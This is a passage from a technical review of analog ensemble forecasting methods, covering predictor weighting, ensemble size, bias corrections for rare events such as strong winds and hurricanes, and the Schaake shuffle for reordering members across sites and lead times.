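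Adding an irrelevant predictor makes the selected analogs match today's forecast less closely in the variables that matter. In an invented example, an archive holds 360 forecasts for one station, with wind speeds spread evenly between 0 and 12 m/s, and today's forecast is 6 m/s. The 21 past forecasts closest in wind speed differ from today's by 0.2 m/s on average. Adding a second predictor with the same weight but no relation to the wind raises the average difference in wind speed to 0.7 m/s. With two irrelevant predictors it is 1.1 m/s, and with 21 days picked at random it would be 3 m/s. A predictor that rises and falls with the wind increases the difference much less, because a day that matches in one usually matches in the other.

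Taillardat and colleagues warn that useless predictors can mislead an analog search, but in their test of French rainfall a large set beat a small one. With equal weights, the full set of more than 60 predictors had a CRPS of 0.528 mm, compared with 0.538 mm for a set of four. All four described the amount or chance of rain, while the full set also covered humidity, cloud, wind and instability. The result suggests that rainfall forecasts alone do not describe a rainy day well enough. It doesn't show that 60 is a good number, since both sets did worse than the uncorrected ensemble, which scored 0.469 mm.

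### Searching for weights

Only the ratios between the metric's weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every distance and leaves the order of the analogs unchanged. Researchers therefore often make the weights sum to 1 and vary them in steps of 0.1. An exhaustive search then tries every combination and keeps the one with the best score on past data.

With five predictors, there are 14!/(10! × 4!) = 1,001 combinations of weights that are multiples of 0.1 and sum to 1, because each combination corresponds to one arrangement of ten dots and four dividers in a row. Six predictors give 3,003 combinations and ten give 92,378. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the count for five predictors to 10,626. The program has to forecast the whole training period once for each combination, so most users of this method start with a handful of candidate predictors.

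*Predictor-weighting strategies for probabilistic wind power forecasting with an analog ensemble* (2015) reports an exhaustive search for the predictor weights that minimized the CRPS at five onshore and offshore wind farms in Europe and the United States. The search covered both fixed and changing weights. The predictors came from ECMWF's high-resolution deterministic forecast and included wind at several heights, pressure and temperature. The optimized weighting improved the forecasts by up to 20% over an analog ensemble that compared only wind speed and direction at 10 m.

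That figure is the largest gain, and some of it probably came from adding wind forecasts at more useful heights, since turbine hubs often stand about 100 m above the ground. The search also beat versions that used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated predictors with a few uncorrelated combinations. These capture most of the variation between forecasts, but that variation is not necessarily relevant to wind power.

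Stepwise selection, also called forward selection, needs far fewer tests. The program first tries every predictor alone and keeps the best. It then pairs that one with each of the others, trying all the weights, and keeps the best pair. It continues adding predictors this way until another one no longer improves the score by some minimum amount. In *Optimizing Analog Ensembles for Sub-Daily Precipitation Forecasts* (2022), researchers in British Columbia used this approach to choose from 41 candidate variables for forecasting rainfall at 46 stations. Choosing three predictors takes 41 tests in the first step, 40 × 9 = 360 in the second and 39 × 36 = 1,404 in the third, or 1,805 in all. An exhaustive search would take about 10 billion.

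Stepwise selection can miss two predictors that help only together. For instance, cloud cover and wind speed together determine whether cold air pools in a valley at night. The British Columbia researchers report that, in an earlier comparison, stepwise selection performed nearly as well as an exhaustive search. They also devised a faster version without losing forecast skill.

The method that takes the least computation weights each predictor by the strength of its correlation with the predictand, with no search. For French rainfall, Taillardat and colleagues found that this gave the same CRPS as equal weights, 0.528 mm, probably because their many near-duplicate predictors all get high weights and count several times. Weights based on how often a random forest (a large set of decision trees) selected each predictor lowered the score to 0.525 mm, a 0.6% improvement that is within the error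 of the estimate. *Automated Input Variable Selection for Analog Methods Using Genetic Algorithms* (Horton, Grimm and Martius, 2024) instead describes a broader search, in which a program repeatedly combines and alters its best settings.

### Overfitting and weights for each site

When 1,001 weight combinations are compared on one year of data, the best score is partly due to luck. If all the combinations were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1%, the best would look about 3% better than average. Similar weights get similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with more predictors, finer weight steps and shorter archives. Tuned weights can be tested fairly only on dates that were not used to tune them.

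Cervone, Clemente-Harding and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term photovoltaic power forecasting using Artificial Neural Networks and an Analog Ensemble*, ran such a test at three Italian solar power plants. They tuned the weights separately for each plant on one year of data, then made forecasts for the following six to twelve months. The predictors were forecasts of sunlight at the ground, cloud cover and temperature, and the sun's compass direction and height above the horizon. The scores are percentages of each plant's capacity.

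| Plant | Sunlight | Cloud | Temperature | Sun direction | Sun height | CRPS, equal weights | CRPS, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Calabria | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| Sicily | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

Tuning helped at all three plants, by 3.6%, 2.5% and 0.7%. These gains are much smaller than the 20% from wind power, but here the same five predictors were available to both versions.

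The weights differ a lot between plants, and Cervone and colleagues link the heavy weight on cloud in Lombardy to its cloudier climate. At the five wind farms, the best combination depended strongly on terrain, local wind regimes and the layering of the air. These differences are a reason to tune each site separately, but the individual weights are not very stable. When Cervone and colleagues added a sixth predictor in Sicily, the weight on cloud fell from 0.4 to 0 and the weight on temperature rose from 0 to 0.3. Several combinations probably score too similarly for a year of data to separate them.

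The British Columbia researchers went further and chose predictors for each station and each season. With 4.75 years of training data, each choice rested on about 430 days, many of them dry. To guard against overfitting, they tested on a separate year and, when tuning the weights on a given date, excluded all analogs within 15 days of it. Cervone and colleagues excluded only the date itself. The days just before and after a given date often belong to the same spell of weather, so including them makes the search look better than it will in real forecasting, where the following days are still unknown.

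The best weights can also depend on the score used for tuning. Cervone and colleagues minimized the error of the ensemble mean, while the British Columbia researchers used a version of the CRPS that emphasizes the wettest quarter of rain events, because heavy rain matters most for dams and floods.

### How many analogs to keep

A small ensemble samples the distribution poorly, and a large one includes poor matches. The wind example can show where the balance lies. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and the table gives the percentage by which the expected CRPS exceeds that of a perfect ensemble with unlimited members. (The calculation treats all the distributions as bell curves.)

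| Members kept, out of 360 | Wind speed only | Wind speed and two irrelevant predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 13% |
| 21 | 5% | 9% |
| 30 | 3% | 8% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

With wind speed as the only predictor, the score improves up to about 75 members. With the two irrelevant predictors added, the best size is about 30, because even the closest analogs match the wind speed less well. In both cases the score is nearly flat around its minimum, so an ensemble ten members larger or smaller than the best size does almost as well.

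For rainfall in British Columbia, the best ensemble size averaged about 30 members, chosen from roughly 1,700 past runs. Cervone and colleagues used 21 members and mention a rule of thumb, the square root of the number of past forecasts, which gives 19 for one year. This rule matches the theory of Bénézet and colleagues when the search compares two independent features. With four features, the best number of analogs grows only as the cube root of the archive length, so the rule would give too many analogs for a long archive.

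The best ensemble size also differs from day to day. An ordinary forecast has many close matches and a rare one has few, so a fixed number is too small for ordinary forecasts or too large for rare ones. In their 2013 poster, Delle Monache and colleagues used the distance to decide how many matches to keep for each forecast. They wanted enough members for good sampling without pulling the ensemble towards climatology. In one case they kept 46 members instead of 21. They tentatively concluded that a variable number may improve skill.

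### Archive length and model upgrades

A longer archive provides closer matches, but the gain shrinks as more predictors have to match. Doubling the archive halves the average mismatch when wind speed is the only predictor, but cuts it by only a fifth with three unrelated predictors. In the example, the 21 best analogs differ from today's wind by 1.1 m/s with one year of forecasts and by 0.7 m/s with four. The best possible CRPS is 8% worse than perfect with one year and 6% worse with two.

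Forecasting rain takes more data than forecasting wind, because most days are dry. Taillardat and colleagues suggest that their analogs may have scored poorly because their four-year archive was too short.

Adding older years to the archive can hurt if the model has since been upgraded, because an upgrade changes its errors. Suppose the archive contains one year from an old version and one from the new, and the wind after a 6 m/s forecast was on average 1 m/s weaker with the old version than with the new. With two irrelevant predictors, an ensemble that draws on both years has a CRPS 11% worse than a perfect ensemble's. With only the newer year, the figure is 8%, so the old forecasts are better discarded. If the upgrade shifted the bias by only 0.5 m/s, the figure with both years is 7%, and the old forecasts are worth keeping. A forecaster can decide by running the search with and without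 the old forecasts on recent dates.

Reforecasts avoid the dilemma but require more computing. The British Columbia researchers ran one configuration of a regional model with a 9 km grid for every day from January 2016 to September 2021, about 2,100 three-day runs. They point out that such an archive is most useful if the same configuration is then used for the daily forecasts.

Some researchers search a reanalysis instead of an archive of past forecasts. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a model with observations. Reanalyses cover decades, but new observations regularly correct the model, so its errors don't grow with lead time as a forecast's errors do. An ensemble built this way can correct for local terrain, but it can't show how uncertain a three-day forecast is.

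### Seasonal windows and borrowed cases

Searching only within 45 days of the current calendar date, as Hamill and Whitaker did, helps when a model's errors depend on the season in ways the predictors don't capture, for instance because the model handles snow-covered ground badly. It also discards three quarters of the archive, which they had enough data to do with 25 years of forecasts. In the wind example with three predictors, this window reduces a four-year archive to one year, and the average mismatch goes back up from 0.7 to 1.1 m/s.

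A less restrictive option is to add a predictor that varies with the season. Cervone and colleagues included the sun's height above the horizon because, at a fixed hour, it depends only on the date. Its tuned weight was 0 at two plants and 0.1 at the third, probably because the forecast of sunlight already reflects the season.

Search space extension instead enlarges the pool by adding cases from other places with a similar climate and terrain. Pooling ten similar stations gives each one ten times as many candidates, which helps most with heavy rain. The number of independent cases rises by less than that, because one storm often hits several of the stations. The borrowed observations also include local effects from the station where they were made, so a valley floor is a poor source for a hilltop. According to *Optimizing Analog Ensembles for Sub-Daily Precipitation Forecasts*, borrowing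 cases significantly improves forecasts of heavy rain but needs a fairly large region with many stations.

One extension of the method also searches neighbouring forecast hours. For a 15-hour forecast, the search can also include past forecasts for 14 and 16 hours ahead, which triples the number of candidates. This improved every measure of performance, and by more than tuning the weights and matching trends over time did together.

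The extra candidates come from the same days, so they add few new weather situations. They probably help by allowing for differences in timing. If a front arrived at hour 14 in a past forecast and arrives at hour 15 today, a flexible search can line up the two fronts, while a strict one compares different parts of them. The flexible search works for rain, where the model's errors change little from one hour to the next. It would work badly for a solar plant near sunrise, where output can be several times higher an hour later.

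### Solar and wind power

The method forecasts power directly when a plant's measured output is used as the observation. In *An analog ensemble for short-term probabilistic solar power forecast*, Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2015) tested this at three solar farms in Italy. They compared it with quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each percentile of the outcome, and with an ensemble of the 20 most recent power measurements for the same lead time. The analog ensemble matched quantile regression for common events and had more skill for rare events and when the sun was low.

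In a later test by Cervone and colleagues, the mean of the tuned analog ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 7.6% of capacity at the 4.99 MW Calabrian plant, or about 380 kW. A small neural network that predicted a single value from the same variables had an error of 7.1%. Unlike the analog metric, the network can learn that cloud matters more when the sun is high. Cervone and colleagues then added the network's forecast to the analog search as a sixth predictor. Tuning gave it a weight of 0.5 at every plant, and the CRPS fell by a further 1.5% in Lombardy, 3.8% in Calabria and 4.4% in Sicily.

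Some errors at these plants have causes that no predictor describes. Mount Etna sometimes drops ash on the panels in Sicily, and smog dims the sun near Milan. The weather model includes neither, so the search can't pick out the days they affect. Because ash and smog affected the past measurements, they still widen the ensemble's spread and slightly lower its average.

Once a wind turbine starts, its power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full output. A wind of 8 m/s therefore yields about 49% more power than one of 7 m/s, while a 1 m/s difference in a strong wind may not change the power at all. The metric gives both differences the same weight, so it penalizes them too little in moderate winds and more than necessary in strong winds.

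Because of the cube, converting the average forecast wind to power can also underestimate the average power. The five winds from the earlier example (4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.6 and 6.8 m/s) average 5.36 m/s, but the average of their cubes is 8% higher than the cube of their average. An ensemble of past power measurements avoids this error and also includes the losses when turbines stand in each other's wake. However, the old measurements need rescaling if the farm changes, for example because the owner adds turbines.

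*A novel application of an analog ensemble for short-term wind power forecasting* (2015) compared the analog ensemble with quantile regression and two dynamical ensembles, ECMWF's global ensemble and a finer limited-area one. The analog ensemble matched all three for common events and had more skill for rare ones, although it needed only one model run a day.

### Adding recent observations

In solar wind forecasting, the search for analogs can also account for errors a model run has already made. Earlier analog ensembles in this field used no model. They compared the last few days of measurements with every earlier stretch of the record and based the forecast on what followed the closest matches. Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, found that such forecasts can be more accurate than climatology, persistence or the assumption that the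 wind repeats after one solar rotation.

Da Silva and colleagues combined the two approaches in their 2026 study. For each forecast they built a list of numbers from three parts, all at six-hour steps:

- the observed wind speeds of the last 12 hours
- the model's predictions for those same 12 hours
- the model's predictions from now until the target time

They compared this list with every earlier list by Euclidean distance. The first two parts, which describe recent performance, always contribute four numbers in total, and the third contributes four for each day ahead. Recent performance therefore makes up half of the list for a one-day forecast but only an eighth for a seven-day forecast. Giving recent performance less influence as the lead time grows is sensible, but here the lengths of the parts determine how quickly its influence falls.

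They also changed how the matches become a forecast, adding the model's error in each past case to today's prediction instead of using the observed speeds. They weighted each match in proportion to 1/distance². Adding errors avoids the low bias that arises when every match comes from a slower stream than today's, but it assumes that the model's errors are similar for slow and fast streams.

Da Silva and colleagues tried 20 ensemble sizes and 21 lengths of the recent window, from none to five days. The best combination was 275 neighbours and a 12-hour window. These neighbours make up 1.7% of the archive, but many are consecutive six-hour steps from the same episode, so they represent far fewer than 275 independent cases.

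Three days ahead, the central 75% range of the forecasts contained 74.3% of the observations. On average, the percentages from a bell curve of fixed width around the model's prediction were off by nearly seven times as much. The mean of the new forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 71 km/s one day ahead, 87 km/s at three days and 100 km/s at seven, compared with 105, 103 and 115 km/s for the model. Assuming that the wind repeats after 27 days gave an error of 95 km/s. The new method beat this up to five days ahead, but the uncorrected model never did.

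Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings on the same 11 years that they used for the evaluation, though they excluded neighbours within one solar rotation of each test time. Overfitting is a minor worry because they chose only two settings. A bigger concern is that the score they minimized measures reliability and ignores sharpness. A forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of wind speeds every day would score almost perfectly on it. The smaller errors show that the forecasts contain much more information than that, but minimizing the CRPS might have led to a different number of neighbours.

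## Rare and extreme weather

Da Silva and colleagues added past errors to today's prediction partly because their search often found only streams slower than the one forecast. Weather forecasts have the same problem. Alessandrini, Sperati and Delle Monache report in *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) that the standard analog ensemble underestimates strong winds. The error grows as the event becomes rarer in the archive and is worst when the archive is short.

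### Why the ensemble is too mild

In this invented example, the model forecasts a wind of 16 m/s at a station where it has never forecast more than 14.8 m/s. If wind speed is the only predictor, the five best analogs are the five strongest forecasts in the archive.

| Past forecast (m/s) | Observed wind (m/s) | Observed wind plus 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 14.0 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
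| 13.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| 12.6 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| **Mean: 13.5** | **13.0** | **15.0** |

The ensemble mean is 13.0 m/s, which is 3 m/s below today's forecast. Only 0.5 m/s of that difference corrects a model error, because the model's forecasts were 0.5 m/s too high on average on these five occasions. The other 2.5 m/s arises only because the past forecasts were for weaker winds than today's.

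The ensemble also cannot predict a value higher than any in its archive, because every member is a stored observation. If the strongest archived wind is 14.9 m/s, the ensemble gives a zero chance of wind above 15 m/s, whatever the model predicts. This limit can be well below the station's record. For example, the archive for a 15-hour forecast from a midnight run contains only winds measured at 3 pm, and the station's strongest wind may have come at night.

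The bias can appear even when today's forecast is not the highest in the archive. With wind speed as the only predictor, centring 21 analogs on today's forecast requires at least ten stronger past forecasts. In a one-year archive, the ten highest forecasts, or nearly 3% of days, don't meet this condition. In a four-year archive, the share falls to 0.7%. Adding predictors worsens the bias because some of the few strong forecasts will not match today's in temperature or wind direction.

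Keeping fewer analogs reduces the bias but samples the distribution more coarsely. For 30-hour wind forecasts, Eckel and Delle Monache found that 30 members worked best for winds above the median, 28 for the top 10% and 16 for the top 2%. But using a different number for each threshold can produce contradictory probabilities. If only one of the 28 closest analogs was followed by a top-10% wind, that wind was also in the top 2%, and the analog is among the 16 closest, the chance of a top-10% wind is 1/28, or 3.6%. The chance of a top-2% wind is 1/16, or 6.3%, although every top-2% wind is also a top-10% wind. Choosing the number based on the day's forecast instead of the threshold, as Delle Monache and colleagues did in their 2013 poster, avoids this.

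### Shifting the members

The 2019 correction moves every member by an amount that depends on how far today's forecast is from its analogs:

corrected member = stored observation + b × (F − F̄)

F is the current forecast of the predictand, F̄ is the mean of the analog forecasts, and b is the slope of a linear regression of observations on forecasts. A slope of 0.8 means that when the forecast is 1 m/s higher, the observed wind is on average 0.8 m/s higher. In the example, F − F̄ is 2.5 m/s, so this slope raises every member by 2 m/s.

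The last column of the table lists the shifted members. Their mean is 15.0 m/s, and three of the five exceed 15 m/s, so the forecast probability of wind above 15 m/s rises from zero to 60%. If the station then measures 15.5 m/s, the correction lowers the CRPS from 1.79 to 0.39 m/s. The model's own forecast is off by 0.5 m/s in that case, so the uncorrected ensemble is much worse than the single run it started from.

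An earlier version, described in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind and Solar Power Forecasts for Rare Events* (Alessandrini, Delle Monache and Haupt, 2018), adds the whole gap (b = 1). This correction is too large wherever the model exaggerates the difference between strong and moderate winds.

Hu and Calovi's *RAnEnExtra::biasCorrection*, a published implementation of the correction, leaves the threshold to the user. By default it shifts every ensemble, which does little harm on ordinary days, when the analogs lie on both sides of the forecast and the gap is close to zero. Users can also supply a rule that decides from the members whether to apply the shift. The documentation's example corrects only ensembles with a mean above 15. Such a rule can miss the ensembles that most need correction, because the bias lowers the mean. The ensemble in the table has a mean of 13.0 m/s and would stay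 uncorrected. The code also fits one slope to all the forecasts and observations it receives, so if a user passes in many stations at once, stations on a ridge and in a valley get the same fitted slope.

Alessandrini, Sperati and Delle Monache tested the correction on wind observations from more than 500 US stations. It significantly reduced the underestimation and lowered the CRPS for winds above 10 m/s. They attribute the gain to better reliability. This matters because almost any upward shift in the forecasts would improve a score calculated only over days that turned out windy, whereas forecasting strong wind too often also worsens reliability.

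The shift assumes a linear relationship between forecast and observation, and ordinary days largely determine the slope. It also leaves the ensemble's spread unchanged, so if the model's errors are larger in gales than in breezes, the corrected ensemble will be centred correctly but too narrow.

The straight-line adjustment fails for wind power because a turbine already at full output gains nothing from another 2 m/s of wind. Alessandrini, Delle Monache and Haupt instead calculate the adjustment from a power curve, which gives the output at each wind speed. They report a smaller bias at a wind farm in southern Italy and at a solar farm in Kuwait.

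The same bias makes the members too high at the low end of the scale. Alessandrini (2023), in *Recent Developments of Machine Learning for Weather Forecasting*, maps sunlight over the United States on one July day. Under thick cloud, where satellite-based data gave less than 100 W/m², the standard analog ensemble forecast too much sunlight and produced no values below 50 W/m². The correction restored these low values and left the small average bias, −0.8 W/m², almost unchanged.

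Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec, in *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, studied winds that included the bora, a violent downslope wind on the Adriatic coast. Analog methods improved forecasts of rare events in some cases, especially after a statistical correction that made forecasts of strong wind more frequent. The large errors that remained came mainly from brief lulls within a windy spell and from spells that began or ended later than forecast. Raising or lowering the forecast wind speed cannot correct errors in timing.

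### Using past errors as members

Lewis, Olander and colleagues (2021) took another approach to extremes in *Analog Ensemble Methods for Improving Satellite-Based Intensity Estimates of Tropical Cyclones*. They used an algorithm that estimates a storm's strongest wind from satellite images, and searched for past estimates similar to the current one. They then subtracted each analog's past error from the current estimate, much as da Silva and colleagues did for the solar wind.

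This is equivalent to shifting each member by its own amount. If a past estimate was v_k and the true wind was x_k, the new member is x_k + (v − v_k), where v is the current estimate. The ensemble mean moves by the same amount as in the 2018 correction with b = 1. The spread changes too, because the calculation removes the part that came from differences between the analogs' estimates. The two versions have the same spread only if all the past estimates are equal, although Lewis and colleagues write that the spread is the same in both.

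Their archive had about 5,500 estimates in each of two ocean basins, from 2004 to 2020, and each ensemble had 100 members. For the strongest fifth of storms, the error-based version had a smaller bias and a smaller average error than the standard version in both basins. The difference was statistically significant only in the eastern Pacific, which had more storms of extreme strength. There the standard version's larger spreads were too large, and the error-based version was more reliable, which is consistent with the algebra.

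### Rare events and logistic regression

Developers of the method nevertheless recommend it for rare events. Rozoff, Alessandrini and colleagues (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Prediction of Hurricane Intensity with an Analog Ensemble* that the method suits such events because it uses only a small set of the best matches. A logistic regression, by contrast, also draws on hundreds of ordinary days.

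The main evidence that the analog ensemble forecasts rare events well is a 2013 test, in which it did at least as well as logistic regression for winds above 10 m/s. The test also covered winds above 5 m/s and temperatures below 15 °C, but neither is rare in an American spring, so the claim depends on the 10 m/s winds, which are uncommon at most stations but still occur several times a year.

This is consistent with the tail bias because 10 m/s is usually well inside the range of the archive. In the worked example, all five members exceed 10 m/s, so the probability is 100% with or without the shift. The bias changes the probability at 15 m/s. Logistic regression would also fail there, because an archive with no winds above 15 m/s gives it no events to fit.

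The 2013 comparison also measured only relative skill, so the analog ensemble could have forecast strong winds too low and still beaten a regression with larger errors. The 2019 correction improved forecasts above the same 10 m/s threshold. Regression also needs special treatment for extremes, according to *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds* (2024), although post-processing may help most in those cases.

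*Analog-based ensemble model output statistics* combines the two approaches in an EMOS regression that uses analogs. This method had a better Brier score than either ordinary EMOS or an analog ensemble, for both common and rare events. For rare events, it was about as reliable as the analog ensemble and more reliable than ordinary EMOS.

### Analogs for each member of a small ensemble

A dynamical ensemble can also help forecast rare events, because one of its runs may develop a storm that the others do not. Eckel and Delle Monache built a hybrid that finds m analogs for each of n runs and pools their observations.

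In the five-run hybrids from the 2013 poster by Delle Monache and colleagues, skill levelled off as the number of analogs per run grew, because the additional analogs were poorer matches and the runs increasingly selected the same dates. With ten runs, the best number of analogs per run for 30-hour wind forecasts was 12 for winds above the median, 16 for the top 10% and 20 for the top 2%.

In an example from Eckel and Delle Monache's slides, a 36-hour temperature forecast for Seattle's airport, one past date was among the eight best analogs for six of the ten runs. A hybrid with 80 members can therefore represent far fewer than 80 separate past situations.

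Eckel and Delle Monache (2016) compared the hybrid with the pure analog ensemble and with a dynamical ensemble corrected by logistic regression. The hybrid performed best for temperature but underperformed for wind. They attributed the difference to the Canadian ensemble, whose spread was informative for temperature but not for wind.

A hybrid that pools the analogs of ten model runs counts part of the uncertainty twice. Suppose the errors of a single run have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s and the spread among the ten runs is 0.8 m/s. The analogs of each run already have a spread of about 1.5 m/s, because they reflect all the errors such runs have made, including those from an imperfect starting state. Pooling the ten groups gives a spread of √(1.5² + 0.8²), or 1.7 m/s. But the mean of ten runs is usually more accurate than one run, so the right spread is below 1.5 m/s.

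The hybrid ensemble is wider, but its spread can vary with the day. When the runs differ by only 0.2 m/s, the pooled spread stays at about 1.5 m/s, and when they differ by 2 m/s it rises to 2.5 m/s. This variation justifies the extra width only if the runs disagree more on uncertain days, which they did not for the Canadian wind forecasts.

The hybrid also cannot forecast values more extreme than those in the archive. A run that predicts a record gale gets the same milder analogs as a single forecast would. Eckel and Delle Monache suggested that the approach might work better with an ensemble built from several different models, whose runs would differ more.

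### Hurricanes

Tropical cyclones are a hard test for the analog ensemble method because they are rare. The archive does not contain hundreds of storms for any one place, so researchers search all the forecasts for an ocean basin and compare features of the storm and its surroundings. They use the method to predict the storm's intensity, defined as its strongest sustained wind.

Rozoff and colleagues used reforecasts from the Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting model (HWRF), a US model built for hurricanes. Their 2,023 runs from 2008 to 2013 covered only 77 Atlantic storms, or about 26 runs per storm. Through tuning, they kept three of 51 candidate predictors: the forecast intensity, the direction in which the storm was moving, and a measure of how strongly the rotation of its core resists inward or outward motion.

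In a test on 626 runs from August 2012 onwards, the mean of the 20-member ensemble had an average error 7.7% smaller than HWRF's. With forecast intensity as the only predictor, the improvement was 6.2%, so most of the gain came from that variable. The method was most useful in the first 48 hours.

After a model upgrade, Rozoff and colleagues had 1,110 Atlantic reforecasts from the 2015 version of HWRF, about half as many as before. *Probabilistic Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Intensity with an Analog Ensemble* (2018) reports results for that version, using forecasts from 2011 to 2015. The analog ensemble had smaller errors than HWRF at every lead time tested in the eastern Pacific, but only up to 24 hours in the Atlantic. The smaller archive may explain the weaker Atlantic result, although an improved HWRF would also have left less to correct. The ensemble's spread matched its errors very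 well.

Lewis, Rozoff and colleagues (2020) studied a rarer event, the rapid intensification of storms, in *Performance of the HWRF Rapid Intensification Analog Ensemble*. A storm intensifies rapidly if its strongest wind rises by at least 30 knots (15 m/s) in 24 hours, 55 knots in 48 hours or 65 knots in 72 hours. Roughly one forecast period in 20 meets each criterion. They ran a 20-member ensemble in real time in 2018, with an archive of 1,146 Atlantic and 1,372 eastern Pacific forecasts, and added results from a similar trial in 2017.

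| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tested | 907 | 735 | 594 |
| Share followed by rapid intensification | 11.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Approximate number of events | 105 | 56 | 32 |

The analog ensemble was the only method with significant skill at all three lead times. At 72 hours it was significantly better than HWRF and both operational statistical models. The improvement over HWRF is less meaningful because Lewis and colleagues scored its single run as a probability of either 0 or 100%, and the Brier score heavily penalizes such forecasts when they are wrong. At 24 hours the statistical models separated events from non-events better, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the analog ensemble. The analog ensemble's probabilities were also somewhat too high, especially above 60%.

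Hurricane Michael strengthened almost continuously until it hit Florida in 2018, and the HWRF model predicted this well. Similar past forecasts had often preceded rapid intensification, so the analog ensemble gave this a 60 to 70% chance for many 24-hour periods, while the statistical models gave it 20 to 50%.

Florence intensified rapidly in early September, although the surrounding air was dry and the change in wind with height would normally have disrupted the storm. HWRF predicted intensity changes of no more than about 15 knots, and the analog ensemble gave rapid intensification a probability near zero. The 2019 correction would not have helped, because it responds to unusual forecasts and this one was ordinary.

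Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. HWRF may have misjudged the winds and moisture around the storm, or it may have had them right while the archive contained too few storms that had strengthened in such conditions. A longer archive would help only in the second case. Even then, it would likely raise the probability to only a few percent, because most storms in those conditions do not intensify rapidly.

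## Producing realistic maps and time series

The analog ensemble forecasts one place and one lead time at a time, but many decisions depend on several at once. A dam operator needs the total rain over a river basin for the next three days, and a grid operator needs the combined output of all the wind farms in a region. Separate searches can give a good distribution for each place, but they don't determine which value at one place goes with which value at another.

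### Members from different days

If the program numbers the members from the closest analog to the least close, member 3 in one grid cell might be the wind of 19 November, and member 3 in the next cell the wind of 4 February. A map of member 3 then combines winds from unrelated days, and a graph of member 3 over 48 hours jumps from one past weather situation to another. Neighbouring cells have similar forecasts, so their searches often find some of the same dates, but seldom in the same order.

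In an invented example, a storm is approaching two wind farms, and each farm's ensemble gives a 20% chance of wind strong enough to shut down the turbines. Pairing the members at random gives a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both farms shut down. But the same storm would hit both, so when the wind at one farm is stronger than forecast, it usually is at the other too. If the forecast errors follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6, the true chance is about 10%.

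Forecasts of regional totals are wrong for the same reason. Suppose the ensembles of ten wind farms each have a spread of 20 MW. If the members are unrelated from farm to farm, high values at some farms cancel low values at others, and the total has a spread of √10 × 20, or about 63 MW. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair of farms, the spread should be 160 MW. Each farm's forecast is right in both cases, so the error does not show up in scores calculated separately for each farm.

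Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004), in *The Schaake shuffle*, measured this loss in a different statistical method, which used regression to turn a global model's output into 100-member forecasts of rain and temperature at stations in and around four US river basins. For about the first five days, the correlations between stations were considerably lower than observed, and at longer lead times they were close to zero. At short lead times the regression forecasts rise and fall together at neighbouring stations, which gives the members some correlation. Later the forecasts contain little information, and nearly all the variation comes from separate random draws for each station.

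### From stations to grids

The problem becomes more visible when the method produces a map. Until 2017, researchers had used the analog ensemble mainly at places with instruments. Sperati, Alessandrini and Delle Monache (2017), in *Gridded probabilistic weather forecasts with an analog ensemble*, extended it to a grid by replacing the observations with an analysis, a weather centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time. They treated every grid point as a separate station and used ECMWF's deterministic forecasts and analyses to forecast 10 m wind speed up to six days ahead.

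An analysis has a value for every grid point, but it contains no detail finer than its grid, so the ensemble members no longer include the effect of a single hollow or row of trees. The analysis is also partly a product of the model. Where it is biased, the ensemble has the same bias, and verifying the ensemble against that analysis will not reveal the bias.

Sperati and colleagues compared their forecasts with a calibrated version of ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. The analog ensemble did better for the first two days and remained competitive on the third. From 72 to 144 hours ahead, the dynamical ensemble had more skill, though it needed about six times as much computing. A likely reason is that the single run used by the analog ensemble may have developed the wrong weather by then, so the search finds good analogs of that wrong weather. A dynamical ensemble has other runs that may have developed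 it correctly.

Sperati and colleagues searched for analogs separately at each grid point, so they expected noise to degrade the correlations in space and time. They therefore reordered the ensemble members with the Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues had described in 2004 and which is named after the hydrologist John Schaake.

### The Schaake shuffle

The shuffle leaves every value in the ensemble as it is and changes only which values belong to the same member. It takes the pattern from real past days:

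1. Choose as many past dates as there are members, and use the same dates for every place.
2. At each place, rank the values observed on those dates from lowest to highest.
3. At each place, arrange the members so that they have the same order of ranks.

This invented example has three members and two sites, a ridge and a valley. Winds are in m/s, with ranks in brackets.

| Past date | Observed on the ridge | Observed in the valley |
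|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 7 (2) | 4 (1) |
| 20 January | 4 (1) | 5 (2) |
| 3 February | 11 (3) | 6 (3) |

Today's ensemble has winds of 6, 9 and 13 m/s on the ridge and 3, 5 and 8 m/s in the valley. On 12 January the ridge had its middle value and the valley its lowest, so the first member combines 9 m/s on the ridge with 3 m/s in the valley.

| Member | Ridge and valley before | Ridge and valley after |
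|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 8 | 9 and 3 |
| 2 | 13 and 3 | 6 and 5 |
| 3 | 6 and 5 | 13 and 8 |

Before the shuffle, the member with the strongest wind on the ridge had the weakest wind in the valley. Afterwards the strongest winds at the two sites belong to the same member, just as they occurred together on 3 February. The average over the two sites now ranges from 5.5 to 10.5 m/s instead of 5.5 to 8.5 m/s.

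Time series work the same way. For the 48-hour forecast, the program ranks the values observed 48 hours after each of the chosen dates. Because the dates are the same for all lead times, each member rises and falls as the weather did after one of those dates. The method can also link variables such as rain and temperature.

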